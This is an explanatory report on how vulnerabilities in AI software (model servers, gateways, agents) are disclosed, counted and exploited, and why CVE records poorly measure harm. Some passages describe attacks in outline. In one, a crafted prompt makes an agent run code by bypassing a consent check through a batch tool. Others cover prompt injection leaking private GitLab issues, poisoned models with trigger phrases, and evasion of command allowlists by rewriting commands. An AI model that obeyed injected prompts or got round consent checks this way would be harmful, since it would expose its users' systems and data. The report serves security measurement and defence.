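# Measuring real-world exploitation of AI software vulnerabilities beyond disclosure records

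## What are vulnerabilities, exploits and exploitation in the wild?

A software vulnerability is a weakness in a product that somebody can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system, that is, to read or change what they should not, or to make it stop working. The international CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) Program, which assigns identifiers to publicly known vulnerabilities, gives nearly the same definition in its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026).

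Public databases now list thousands of vulnerabilities in the software that surrounds AI models. These counts are a poor measure of attacks and a worse measure of victims, though people often read them as a measure of danger. Security researchers have separate terms for the steps between a weakness and a victim, but they confuse those terms often enough to make published statistics unreliable.

### The layers of AI software

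AI software here means the programs around a model, not the model itself. Training frameworks and supporting platforms such as Ray let developers build models and spread the work over many machines. Model servers such as Ollama and vLLM load a trained model and answer requests to it over a network. A gateway such as LiteLLM handles every request that an organisation's applications send to models from different companies. Workflow builders such as Langflow and Dify let people assemble AI applications from ready-made blocks on a web page. Agents are programs in which a language model chooses actions, such as running commands or sending messages. They are open to prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to make the model act on their behalf by placing text where the model will read it.

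Other papers divide AI software differently. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) separates it into infrastructure, tools, agent behaviour and the model. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) sorts code by function, from packaging and model loading to web interfaces. Where AI software ends is also partly a matter of choice, because all of these products depend on other people's code. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) traced 48 AI projects to 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code.

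Attackers have ordinary reasons to break in. If a model server has no login, strangers can use its expensive graphics processors for free, as Yang and colleagues point out. A badly placed configuration file exposes API keys, the secret strings a program uses to identify itself to a paid service. Some workflow builders include blocks that run code, so an attacker who takes over the builder also controls the machine it runs on.

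Captured attack tools fit this account. Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026), in *InferD*, put imitation AI services online and recovered a program that attackers had sent to their fake LiteLLM gateway. The program was written to search the host for about 80 named secrets, including those for OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud, Slack and the payment company Stripe. Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, in *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, watched two intruders on real copies of Langflow that their firm, VulnCheck, had put online as bait. One installed a tool that collected credentials and sent them out. The other mined cryptocurrency, switched off the machine's audit log and began scanning for further targets.

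Much of this software is also easy to reach. Hammouchi and Lenzini attribute this more to default settings than to carelessness. For example, Ray's control panel has no login by design, on the assumption that the operator's firewall will keep strangers out, but some operators have no such firewall.

### One flaw, from discovery to attack

Suppose a popular model server, Larkserve, has a function that downloads models by name. A researcher reading the code notices that the function accepts names containing "../", which means "one folder up", so it can be made to write a file anywhere on the machine. This flaw is a vulnerability. Ollama had a real one of the same kind, CVE-2024-37032. The researcher then writes a Python script that uses the flaw to run a command on her own copy of the server. The script is an exploit, which is code or a procedure that makes use of a vulnerability. Because she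 wrote it only to demonstrate the problem, it is also a proof of concept.

She reports the flaw privately to the maintainers. They reproduce it and request an identifier from a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation authorised to assign CVE identifiers and publish CVE records. Under the programme's rules, the CNA should assign one whether or not a fix exists. On 20 March the maintainers release a corrected version, the patch. A week later they publish an advisory, which describes the vulnerability and the versions it affects. The CNA publishes the CVE record, a public entry with the identifier, a description and the affected products. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) then adds product data and a CVSS score, a severity rating from 0 to 10. Larkserve's flaw gets 9.8. The score describes how bad the flaw could be but doesn't show whether anyone is using it in attacks.

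Vendors usually patch a vulnerability before announcing it publicly. In 78% of the cases in *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024), the vendor's fix preceded its announcement, by about 17 days on average.

The advisory helps attackers as well as owners. On 29 March a stranger posts a working exploit online. The next day, machines in several countries start scanning the internet, checking whether each address runs Larkserve and which version. On 2 April somebody sends the exploit to 4,000 addresses. Most of the servers there already run the patched version. Fifty are decoy systems, also known as honeypots or canaries, which researchers put online to watch attacks. On sixty ordinary servers, the command runs and copies out the API keys.

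This is exploitation in the wild, the use of an exploit against systems without their owners' permission. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and VulnCheck each keep a list of known exploited vulnerabilities, called CISA KEV and VulnCheck KEV, and either may add the flaw to its list if it receives good evidence of the exploitation. Three weeks later, one of the sixty owners opens a bill for $30,000 of model use that nobody in the company recognises.

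If the attacker had found the flaw in February, before the maintainers or the public knew of it, it would have been a zero-day. Zero-day attacks can go unnoticed for a long time. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) cites an older study by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş that found 18 vulnerabilities attacked before disclosure. The attacks had lasted 312 days on average.

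### The ladder of evidence

The Larkserve story contains seven separate claims, and each needs evidence of its own. From the weakest to the strongest, as evidence of harm, they are:

1. A flaw exists.
2. An exploit works in a laboratory.
3. Someone scans for the flaw.
4. Someone attempts an attack.
5. The attack succeeds on a decoy system.
6. The attack succeeds on a real victim.
7. The victim suffers a measurable loss.

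Public scales for exploitation are coarse. *Exploitation*, from CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, uses three values: none, public proof of concept, and active. Most of the differences that matter for estimating harm are between cases that this scale groups together as "active".

A CVE record is good evidence that software has a flaw, but it does not show that anyone can exploit the flaw on a normally configured machine. Published exploit code does not prove this either, since some of it fails. VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 exploits for vulnerabilities with 2025 identifiers, a 16.5% increase in same-year coverage over the year before. Much of the growth came with AI-generated proofs of concept, some of which were nonfunctional or misleading.

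An exploit that works in a laboratory shows what an attacker could do, but not whether any attacker wants to do it. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) treats public exploit code as the supply of attack technology and exploitation as its use. It describes the two as loosely linked, because many flaws with public exploit code are never exploited and many attacks use unpublished code.

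Confusing the publication of an exploit with its use in an attack can distort a dataset. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, who work at Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, tried to date the first exploitation of several thousand vulnerabilities. In their first run, 40% of the dates were actually the dates when exploits were published, because one data collector had recorded those publications as observed attacks. After they corrected the error, the number of vulnerabilities with any evidence of exploitation fell from 5,620 to 3,574, and the number apparently exploited before disclosure fell from 458 to 86.

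Scanning shows interest, though not always hostile interest. Search engines for internet-connected devices scan, and so do university researchers. Hammouchi and Lenzini recorded 24,192 requests to their imitation services over eight weeks in mid-2026. Of the 2,342 source addresses, 71% sent a single request and never came back, and nearly two thirds of all requests merely fetched the front page or the list of available models. Only 601 requests, about 2.5%, carried an attack program, and they came from three addresses. (The two authors make no claim about AI services in general from one machine, and nobody else should on their behalf.)

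CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, which gives the criteria for the agency's catalogue, does not count scanning or a proof of concept as exploitation. Not every list follows this rule. jericho.blog's *known exploited vulnerabilities kev thoughts part two* (2024) traced one listed flaw to its cited source, a company's post about scanning for a different flaw.

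CISA counts an attempted attack as active exploitation, even when it fails because the target was not vulnerable. A flaw can therefore qualify as "actively exploited" without a single successful break-in, provided somebody tried to run malicious code on a machine without its owner's permission. A reader who wants to know whether there were victims has to look at the evidence behind the label.

A successful attack on a decoy shows that someone who means harm can make the exploit work against the real product, but only if the decoy runs that product. VulnCheck's canaries are real, vulnerable installations that an intruder can take over. Hammouchi and Lenzini's services return canned answers and execute nothing, so they can record only attempts. CISA still classes a success on a honeypot as an attempt, reasoning that the attacker obtains no actual target information.

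Successful attacks on decoys also can't be used to count victims. They measure how active attackers are, because researchers leave decoys unpatched and easy to find, and attackers can compromise the same decoy repeatedly. Reiter and colleagues counted more than 15,000 successful attacks on their Langflow decoys using three vulnerabilities, but could see only hundreds of real Langflow servers that were still online and vulnerable.

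A break-in on a real victim's server may do the victim little harm, for example because the intruder's mining program crashes or the model provider cancels the stolen key the same afternoon. In other cases the loss is large but falls on a different organisation months later, when somebody uses a key from one company's gateway to run up charges or read files at another. One organisation then has evidence of the intrusion and the other has evidence of the loss, and perhaps nobody ever connects the two.

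A vulnerability with no public exploit may still have been exploited, because attackers do not need a public exploit to begin. According to VulnCheck, more than half of the 2025 vulnerabilities used in ransomware attacks first came to light through zero-day exploitation, and roughly a third of them still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026. In their account of missing dates, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy state the general rule that a lack of evidence of exploitation does not establish that none occurred.

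### Four quantities that people confuse

Statistics about AI security usually measure the number of flaws, the number of flaws that attackers exploit, the number of systems that attackers compromise, or the amount of harm. These four measures don't necessarily rise and fall together.

In ordinary software, disclosures have risen without a clear rise in exploitation. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of large US firms early access to a model that is very good at finding vulnerabilities. Mosk compared those firms' disclosures before and after and found that they rose by two thirds or more. The number of the firms' vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within three months of publication stayed at about 6.5 a month. Exploitation is so rare that his figures can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall, though they give no sign that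 attacks kept pace with disclosures. Public exploit code did grow roughly in step with disclosures.

VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* counted 495 vulnerabilities with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, or 1.4 for every 100 CVE records, down from 1.9 a year earlier. Such a ratio can fall because attackers do less or because researchers publish more flaws that attackers ignore. Mosk gives the second explanation for the drop at the Glasswing firms.

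To see all four come apart, go back to Larkserve and give it 100,000 installations and three invented years.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | 40 | 120 | 130 |
| Flaws exploited in the wild | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Servers compromised | 3,000 | 900 | 50 |
| Losses | $12 million | $1.8 million | $20 million |

In the second year the maintainers run a bug-finding model over their old code, and disclosures triple. They also require a password and switch on automatic updates. Attackers exploit one more flaw than before but find far fewer open servers, so prevalence, the share of deployed systems compromised in a given period, drops from 3% to 0.9%. Model providers cap the spending on each key, which halves the average loss per compromised server from $4,000 to $2,000. Losses therefore fall by 85% while the CVE count triples, so the count would be a misleading measure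 of how dangerous Larkserve has become.

In the third year, attackers use a single flaw and reach only fifty servers, but one of them belongs to a hospital group and holds the credentials for its patient records. That intrusion accounts for nearly all of the $20 million.

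## What does a CVE record establish about AI and agent software?

A CVE record establishes that a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) has declared a flaw in a named product. The record may also give a severity score, a fix and a note on exploitation. The rules for creating records leave out some well-known ways of attacking AI systems, including most jailbreaks.

### One record, field by field

On 25 August 2026 Amazon published CVE-2026-78379, which concerns Strands Agents Tools, a package of ready-made tools for AI agents. One tool, python_repl, lets an agent run Python code after a human has agreed, and another, batch, lets the agent call other tools. An attacker who got a crafted prompt to the agent could make it call python_repl through batch with a setting that turned off the consent request, and could then run code on the agent's machine. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for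 LLM Prompting*, a page in a European vulnerability database, reproduces the whole record.

| Field | Content | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Reserved 24 August, published 25 August | When Amazon took a number and when the record appeared, but not when anybody found the flaw |
| Assigner | Amazon | Who vouches for the record |
| Affected product | strands-agents-tools, all versions before 0.8.5 | Which copies have the flaw, but not how many are in use |
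| Description | Consent bypass through the batch tool | How an attack would work |
| Weakness type | CWE-1427, improper neutralisation of input used for LLM prompting | The kind of mistake, in the assigner's opinion |
| References | The 0.8.5 release and an Amazon security bulletin | That a fix and a public notice exist |
| Discovery | "Unknown" | Nothing |
| CVSS score | 9.2 (version 4.0 of the scale), 8.1 (version 3.1) | How bad a successful attack could be |
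| Exploit maturity | "Not defined" | Nothing |
| CISA's addition | Exploitation: none | That CISA had no evidence of exploitation when it made the entry |

The CVE Program's rules require few of these fields. A record must identify at least one product that has or may have the flaw, state the flaw's type or cause, and include a description and a public reference. The rules recommend giving the fixed version, but do not require a CNA to score the flaw or look for attacks.

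The assigner's name matters because it can show whether a record comes from the software's vendor or a third party. Amazon was writing about its own code and had shipped a fix. CVE-2026-77931, about the media manager MoviePilot, comes from VulnCheck, which acted as CNA for somebody else's project. The record cites a write-up by the security firm Lasso and VulnCheck's advisory, and it lists no fixed version. It may be accurate, but nothing in it indicates that MoviePilot's maintainer has confirmed the flaw.

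Assigning a weakness type from CWE, the Common Weakness Enumeration catalogue of software mistakes, also takes judgement. The guidance for CWE-1427, which CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* reproduces, warns that jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection may belong in a different class. (In indirect injection, the hostile text reaches the model through a web page or file, not from the user.) VulnCheck assigned CWE-1427 to MoviePilot's flaw even though the hostile text arrives through web pages and torrent listings. Anyone who collects prompt injection flaws by searching for CWE-1427 will therefore get results that depend on how each CNA interpreted the label.

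The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 29 October describe the system as "attestation based", meaning that a CNA vouches for the flaw and no central body tests it. At the same meeting, board members worried about a rising volume of unconfirmed reports, including AI-assisted findings and students' coursework submissions. The rules still favour publication. A CNA needs "reasonable evidence", but if it cannot decide after an honest effort, it should assign an identifier.

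The CVE programme has stricter requirements for the AI companies that search other people's code for flaws. Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* requires reproducible evidence and human validation. It also bars identifiers for flaws that an attacker could reach only in an unsupported or unrealistic installation, a test that the general rules don't include.

### What the rules count as a vulnerability

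Version 4.2.0 of the CNA Operational Rules took effect on the day Amazon published its record. The second half of its definition of a vulnerability covers any behaviour that allows somebody to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". The word "implicit" matters a great deal for agents, because users take for granted some rules that may not be written down, such as that a coding assistant must not send their passwords to a stranger's website.

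If a supplier decides that its product has a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree, but no rule requires them to accept a supplier's denial. The supplier, or whichever CNA has the most appropriate scope, gets the first chance to assign an identifier. If the flaw is already public and that CNA refuses or does not respond within 72 hours, a Root (an organisation that supervises other CNAs) must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability and, if so, direct another CNA to assign an identifier.

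If a flaw is not yet public and the supplier denies it, the researcher who found it has to open a dispute. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 7 January describe one such dispute without naming the parties. The supplier did not consider the reported issue a vulnerability, so a second CNA took up the researcher's case and eventually published the record itself. A record can therefore exist over the supplier's objection, but there may be no record if the researcher gives up early.

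The number of records that one discovery produces depends on the CVE programme's test of independent fixability. Two flaws should get separate identifiers if developers could fix one without fixing the other. When a CNA is unsure, it should assign a single identifier. Ten products that contain the same faulty library code share one identifier, but ten products that each misuse a function that can be used safely need one each. One underlying mistake can therefore produce one record or ten, even if the danger to users is the same.

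CNAs do not always give each distinct flaw its own identifier. On 2 September 2026, the CVE Board discussed records that bundle several flaws under one identifier (CVE Program, *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, 2026). The board planned a vote on replacing "should" with "must" in the relevant rules and asked staff to identify the known bundles.

Hosted services, which a supplier runs on its own machines, can have CVE records too. A CNA must not decide whether to assign an identifier solely because a product is a cloud service or uses AI, and a record that covers only hosted products carries a tag saying so. The CVE Program recommends that the supplier disclose a flaw and assign an identifier if the flaw could cause significant harm, or if people outside the company need to act or assess their risk. Because this is only a recommendation, a company can fix a flaw on its own servers without disclosing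 it or creating a record, and still break no binding rule.

OpenAI, which is a CNA, uses this latitude in its policy. OpenAI (2025) states that the company will generally not reserve identifiers for server-side issues. It assigns them mainly for software it distributes, and only for flaws that outsiders report. By contrast, GitLab, which sells a platform for storing and managing code, published CVE-2026-96893 in October 2026 for a flaw that one of its own employees had found. The flaw allowed commands to be inserted into the instructions of GitLab's AI agent. GitLab would therefore have more records than OpenAI if their products were equally faulty.

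### Five cases

The rules mention artificial intelligence once, in the provision about types of technology. For everything else a CNA has to reason from general principles.

A model server that loads files in pickle can run an attacker's code, because this Python format can contain instructions as well as data. A server that loads untrusted pickle files without warning or protection has a vulnerability. Since safer ways of loading models exist, each server that makes this mistake needs its own CVE identifier. The malicious file does not get one, because Rule 4.1.7 forbids CNAs to treat general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability, regardless of how many people download it.

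A missing login falls under rule 4.1.3, on insecure defaults, which the programme expanded in August. CNAs should treat a default setting as a vulnerability if it permits direct exploitation or would surprise users. They may decline to do so if the default is consistently well documented and widely known. Ray's control panel, which has no login by design, arguably fits both descriptions, so two careful CNAs could reach opposite conclusions. When a supplier changes a default to close the hole, other CNAs should accept that the old default was a vulnerability, so making a product safer can lead to a new CVE record. If an owner knowingly switches off a login that was enabled by default, there is normally no record, even though the server is just as open to attackers.

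A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its makers trained it to refuse. Rule 4.1.6 makes it hard to count a jailbreak as a vulnerability, because getting past "inherently imperfect" detection or protection normally doesn't qualify. Safety training and content filters fit that description well, since they stop many bad requests but miss others. Many jailbreaks also do no damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability, because the user gets forbidden text but every server works as before. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its policy outright.

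Rule 4.1.6 has exceptions for techniques that are fundamentally ineffective and for specific flaws in how someone implemented a technique. For example, if a filter reads only the first thousand words of each request, an attacker could hide the forbidden part at the end of a longer one. The filter's limit is an ordinary bug, and a CNA could assign it a CVE identifier if it had security consequences.

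Prompt injection that leaks data has a better claim to a CVE record. GCVE's *CWE 1427* includes an earlier GitLab record for a flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, a page where a team discusses a bug or task. GitLab's access controls were supposed to keep outsiders from reading that page, so the flaw clearly harmed confidentiality. GitLab's customers also had to install a new version, which is one of the situations where a CNA should publish a record. A similar leak in a hosted chatbot might leave no record, because the company could fix it without its customers doing anything.

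The last case is a poisoned model, whose training data or weights an attacker has altered to make it misbehave, for instance whenever a secret phrase appears. Under rule 4.1.8, CNAs "may" treat a product that someone has modified to be malicious as a vulnerability. If an intruder replaced a popular model's weights with a poisoned copy, a CNA could publish a record but would not have to. A model that its author designed to be malicious from the start looks more like the malicious code in rule 4.1.7, so it would probably not get a record.

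### The working group's unpublished playbook

These are interpretations of general rules. The CVE Program formed an AI working group in 2024 and has been trying to supply more specific rules since then. *No CVE, no problem?*, Keller's post on the security firm Zafran's blog, reports the group's early conclusions that a prompt injection could qualify for an identifier if it produces a classic weakness, such as exposure of personal data, but generally would not if it only evades detection. This matches the different treatment of the jailbreak and the GitLab leak above.

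The group then began writing a playbook. In April 2025, the CVE Program (2025) expected to review a first draft in May, along with a proposal to put AI tags on records. Such tags would have helped anyone counting AI flaws, who otherwise has to guess from product names and descriptions which records involve AI.

A draft reached the board on 1 October. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for that day describe it as guidance for organisations that release AI products, particularly on unsafe model loading and prompt injection. The working group told the board that most problems arise in the applications of models and few in the models themselves. Board members asked for the draft to distinguish more clearly between vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploits, and discussed whether to publish a white paper or a blog post. The programme does not appear to have published either by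 December 2026. Version 4.2.0 of the rules, which came almost eleven months after the meeting, contains no AI playbook.

### Should models have identifiers?

NVIDIA, which makes chips and AI software, agrees with the working group and goes further. Its *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a model is a file of numbers that does nothing until other software loads it. It sorts proposed model CVEs into flaws in the surrounding software, tampering in the supply chain, and statistical behaviour such as memorising training data. It argues that the CVE system already covers the first kind, that supply-chain controls suit the second, and that the third is a property of machine learning in general.

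NVIDIA proposes two tests for whether a problem in a model should get a CVE. The model must have failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and the problem must be specific enough to that model that an identifier would help users find and fix it. The company thinks candidates almost always fail both tests. Its one exception is deliberate poisoning, because a poisoned weight file is a discrete object that people can track, but even then NVIDIA often prefers supply-chain controls.

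NVIDIA compares the situation to SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a web form. The database works as designed, and the application is at fault for passing the commands along. The comparison is limited because programmers can prevent SQL injection by separating commands from data in the query, but nobody has an equally reliable way to separate instructions from data in a prompt. Describing a jailbroken model as working as designed is also odd, since its designers trained it to refuse.

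Others want the CVE system, or something like it, to cover model flaws. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* calls for new AI vulnerability standards within the CVE Program. *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, from AI Village, a group that organises public attempts to break AI models, describes the minimum changes that would let the CVE process handle machine-learning flaws. It acknowledges that the scheme was mostly untested. Keller argues that without common names, findings are scattered across blogs and advisories, suppliers label the same issue differently, and scanners lack a defined set of flaws to check for.

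StackAware's *How should we track AI vulnerabilities?* objects to an earlier CISA recommendation because AI systems are non-deterministic, a serious objection that applies to all of these proposals. An identifier is useful because anyone can check whether version 0.8.4 of a package has the flaw and version 0.8.5 does not. But a jailbreak may work on three attempts out of ten, and the company behind a hosted model may change the model overnight without a new version number. StackAware also thinks that CVE records already produce too much noise.

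NVIDIA's argument is persuasive when it comes to repair, since an identifier without a fix gives a system's owner little to do. But an identifier would still help with measurement. Without a common name for an attack, nobody can easily tell when two companies have reported the same attack on the same model. A separate register of model flaws could solve that problem without changing the CVE system.

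### Severity scores and CISA's exploitation field

FIRST, an association of incident response teams, maintains CVSS, according to Vectra AI's *CVE explained*. The scorer answers a fixed set of questions, and a formula turns the answers into a number. For the flaw in Strands Agents Tools, Amazon answered that someone could attack over a network without an account or any action by a user, but only under some special conditions. It also answered that a successful attack would do high damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability.

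None of those questions concerns how many people run the software or whether anyone wants to attack it. The published score is 9.2 whether the agent runs in a sealed test machine or holds a company's cloud credentials. The score also depends on the version of the scale. Under version 3.1, the same flaw scores 8.1 and is rated "high" instead of "critical".

CVSS version 4.0 has one field about attackers, exploit maturity, which Amazon left undefined. The formula scores an undefined value as the worst case, as if attacks were already under way, so a high score is not evidence of attacks.

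The data that CISA adds to many CVE records after publication bears more directly on exploitation. It follows SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization), a method that helps owners decide what to fix first, and includes an "Exploitation" field that uses CERT/CC's three-value scale. The CVE Program notes that CNAs do not commonly supply such data, so CISA's entry is often the only one.

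The timing of these entries limits what they establish. Amazon's record appeared at 19:05 on 25 August, and CISA entered "none" at 19:19. Few attacks on a newly announced flaw could have happened and been detected in those fourteen minutes. The entry was still the same in mid-October, but the record does not show whether CISA had checked again and found nothing or had not checked again. MoviePilot's record, a few minutes old in the same database, had no CISA entry.

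An exploit can also exist for a vulnerability marked "none". CIRCL's copy of the GitLab record about private issues shows "Exploitation: none" beside a reference tagged "exploit". The reference links to the researcher's original report, which requires permission to open. At least one person evidently had a working method that was not public.

The value "active" is much more informative because it requires evidence of actual exploitation, but the field does not record the date of the first attack or the number of victims.

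### What NVD's cut means for AI libraries

Until April 2026, the National Vulnerability Database partly made up for thin records. NIST, the US standards institute that runs it, aimed to "enrich" every record by adding its own score and product data. On 15 April, NIST (2026) announced that it would no longer try to enrich every record. Submissions had risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and those in the first quarter of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year before. NIST had enriched almost 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. On the day of the announcement, NIST computer scientist Harold Booth told a conference, "Our ability to keep up is just not there" (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

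VPN Central's *NIST shifts NVD to a risk-based model as CVE volume keeps climbing* lists the three groups of flaws that NIST now prioritizes: those in CISA KEV, those in software that the federal government uses, and those in "critical software" as a 2021 executive order defines it. All other flaws still appear in the database, labeled "Lowest Priority". NIST moved its unprocessed backlog from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. It also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the CNA has already given one, though anyone may request a score or an analysis by email.

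A young agent library may belong to none of the three groups. Its record then depends on what the CNA supplied, and the quality varies. Amazon's record contains a standard product identifier that a scanner can match against a list of installed software. MoviePilot's has only a link to the project's code repository. The record for Context7, a service that supplies documentation to coding agents, has neither. It also misspells the vendor's name, Upstash, as "Uptash", so a scanner that searches by vendor name would miss it.

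At a CVE Program forum in July, Aubrey Olandt of the software company Red Hat described how incomplete product identifiers lead to manual checks and false alarms (CVE Program, 2026). In August, NIST asked the public how it should modernise the National Vulnerability Database (Poireault, 2026).

The change also biases research on exploitation. NIST aims to enrich a flaw listed in CISA KEV within one business day, while an unexploited flaw in the same library may wait indefinitely. Records with evidence of attacks now get better data, so a researcher who uses NVD's product lists to find AI vulnerabilities will find exploited ones more reliably than unexploited ones and overestimate the share that attackers use.

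## How many AI vulnerabilities have been disclosed, and what do the counts reflect?

Published counts of AI vulnerabilities for 2025 range from 13 to 2,130, mostly because the counters differed in what they treated as AI. None of the counts measures how many flaws AI software contains, because a flaw is counted only after someone has found it, reported it and obtained an identifier.

### Three counts

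The largest count comes from *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues at TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro. They ran a keyword filter over 330,239 CVE records and had a language model check the matches. They identified 6,086 AI records published from 2018 to 2025, including 2,130 in 2025. The 2025 total was 4.42% of that year's 48,164 CVE records and 34.6% higher than in 2024, while CVE records as a whole grew by 17.9%.

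In the eight-year set, 51.4% of records concern GPUs and AI hardware, including NVIDIA's drivers and the libraries that run calculations on its chips. A typical flaw is a memory error that lets a program break out of its container or gain extra privileges on the machine. Such flaws matter to cloud companies that rent out GPUs, but NVIDIA's drivers also run on gaming PCs, and people who read a headline about AI vulnerabilities probably aren't thinking of graphics drivers. Excluding this category leaves 2,959 records.

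The classifier also seems to have made some mistakes. Girnus and colleagues count 102 flaws in servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools and data. They date 95 of these to 2025 and none to 2024, so the other seven must be from 2023 or earlier. Anthropic didn't publish the protocol until November 2024, so those seven records presumably concern something else with the same initials.

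Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, classified about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025 using a group of language-model agents, in which some proposed classifications and others criticised them. About 1.57% of the records, or roughly 2,000, were relevant to AI. Two thirds of these were traditional flaws in the AI supply chain, the software used to build and run AI systems. About 670 records, or 0.52% of the total, were "adversarial", meaning they involved attacks on a model's behaviour, such as prompt injection.

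These two counts cover nearly the same records, so they can be roughly compared. Girnus and colleagues classify 2.8% of their 118,996 records for 2021 to 2024 as AI, almost twice Maugeri's share. Maugeri's set is slightly larger and probably runs into early 2025. If GPU flaws made up half of the AI records in those years too, leaving them out would reduce the 2.8% to about 1.4%, so graphics drivers could account for most of the difference.

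Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (2025) lists four AI vulnerabilities for all of 2024 and thirteen for the first part of 2025. The firm searched the National Vulnerability Database for flaws in AI frameworks and their implementations and tried to leave out secondary tools. Wallarm, an API security company, counted more than 400 for 2024. Fluency Security objects that Wallarm included almost any flaw near an API, whether or not a model was involved.

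The objection is reasonable, but Fluency's own list is hard to defend. The 2024 list omits CVE-2024-37032, a flaw in Ollama, although Ollama is mainly a tool for running models. The 2025 list includes a crash in ASUS AI Suite 3, a motherboard-tuning utility with "AI" in its name. One of the thirteen rows contains two identifiers, so the list has fourteen identifiers in total.

Of these figures, Maugeri's 0.52% comes closest to a count of attacks on models. For model servers, gateways and agents, the subcategory counts from Girnus and colleagues are more useful than their total. They list 1,243 records for language-model tools such as Langflow, vLLM and Dify, and 363 for agents. Of the agent records, 74 appeared in 2024 and 263 in 2025. A record can belong to several subcategories, so these counts can't be added together.

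### What goes into a count

The number of CVE records for a piece of software depends on five things, which multiply:

*records = flaws present × share found × share reported × share that receive an identifier × records per flaw*

The share of flaws found depends on how hard people look and how good their tools are. The number of records per flaw is above one when a single underlying mistake leads to several records, and below one when several flaws share a record.

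Larkserve, an invented model server, has 400 flaws in its code in both its first and second years. In the first year, researchers find 20% of them and report 80% of what they find. Half of the reported flaws receive an identifier, and each of those produces 1.25 records on average, which gives 400 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 1.25 = 40 records. In the second year, the maintainers run a bug-finding model that raises the share found to 60%. If the other rates stay the same, the number of records rises to 120 even though the code has no more flaws than before.

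The counts of 40 and 120 alone don't show which factor changed, because either a tripling of the flaws in the code or a new policy of requesting more identifiers would have produced the same numbers.

The formula does not include attackers. Girnus and colleagues nevertheless infer from the growing number of flaws in AI applications that attackers are following AI adoption into production. Their data show that the people who find and report flaws are following it. Attackers may well be doing the same, since popular software attracts both groups, but showing that requires separate evidence.

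### TensorFlow and the effect of looking

Girnus and colleagues found 194 AI records for 2020 and 539 for 2021. They attribute the jump to Google's security audit of TensorFlow, its framework for training models, and call the spike artificial. Over the same period, AI's share of all CVE records rose from 0.98% to 2.42%, and the number of AI records rated high or critical in severity rose from 20 to 125.

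Disclosures of AI vulnerabilities nearly tripled in twelve months because one company systematically searched TensorFlow's code. Most of the flaws it found had probably been there for some time. Someone who used CVE records to measure danger would have concluded that 2021 was a disastrous year for AI security, when a widely used framework was in fact becoming safer.

Money and attention can also influence where researchers look for vulnerabilities. In 2025 the hacking contest Pwn2Own, which pays for working attacks, added a category for AI infrastructure. Girnus and colleagues expected this to lead to many more findings in model servers, because the same had happened with every product type the contest had added before.

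Counts can also be too low for software that few people examine, or whose flaws rarely reach Western databases. Eight of the 35 AI flaws that researchers submitted to Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which buys information about unpublished vulnerabilities, were in products from the Chinese company Tencent. Girnus and colleagues suspect that Chinese AI platforms are underrepresented in CVE records. Thirty-five cases are too few to estimate the size of any shortfall, but a product may have no records because nobody has checked it.

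### OpenClaw's 470 advisories

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people control through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It went viral at the end of January 2026, and by 3 March it had more stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes) than any other software project on the site. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) covers 470 security advisories for OpenClaw dated between 31 January and 15 April. A coordinated audit produced the first 73. Another 150 followed in the last twelve days of February, while the maintainers were still merging fixes for the first batch, and the remaining 247 arrived by mid-April.

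*ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that by April public trackers had more than 100 advisories for OpenClaw and more than ten published CVE records. Security vendors gave larger totals because they grouped the flaws differently. The CVE records covered perhaps a few percent of what Suwansathit and colleagues collected.

The gap probably exists partly because maintainers can publish an advisory without requesting an identifier. OpenClaw also had little capacity for paperwork. It began as one developer's weekend project and grew to more than 1,800 contributors by late April, but Li and colleagues note that it had no security response team in its first months as a community project.

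The count of 470 advisories also overstates the number of separate mistakes. The component of OpenClaw that checks commands accounts for 77 advisories, and Suwansathit and colleagues trace a large group of these to one assumption, that the text of a command reveals what it will do. OpenClaw keeps a list of commands that the agent may run, and it analyses a command's text to decide whether the command is on the list. This fails because the same command can be written in many ways. An attacker can split it across two lines, shorten the name of an option, or run it through BusyBox, a single program that can act as hundreds of different commands.

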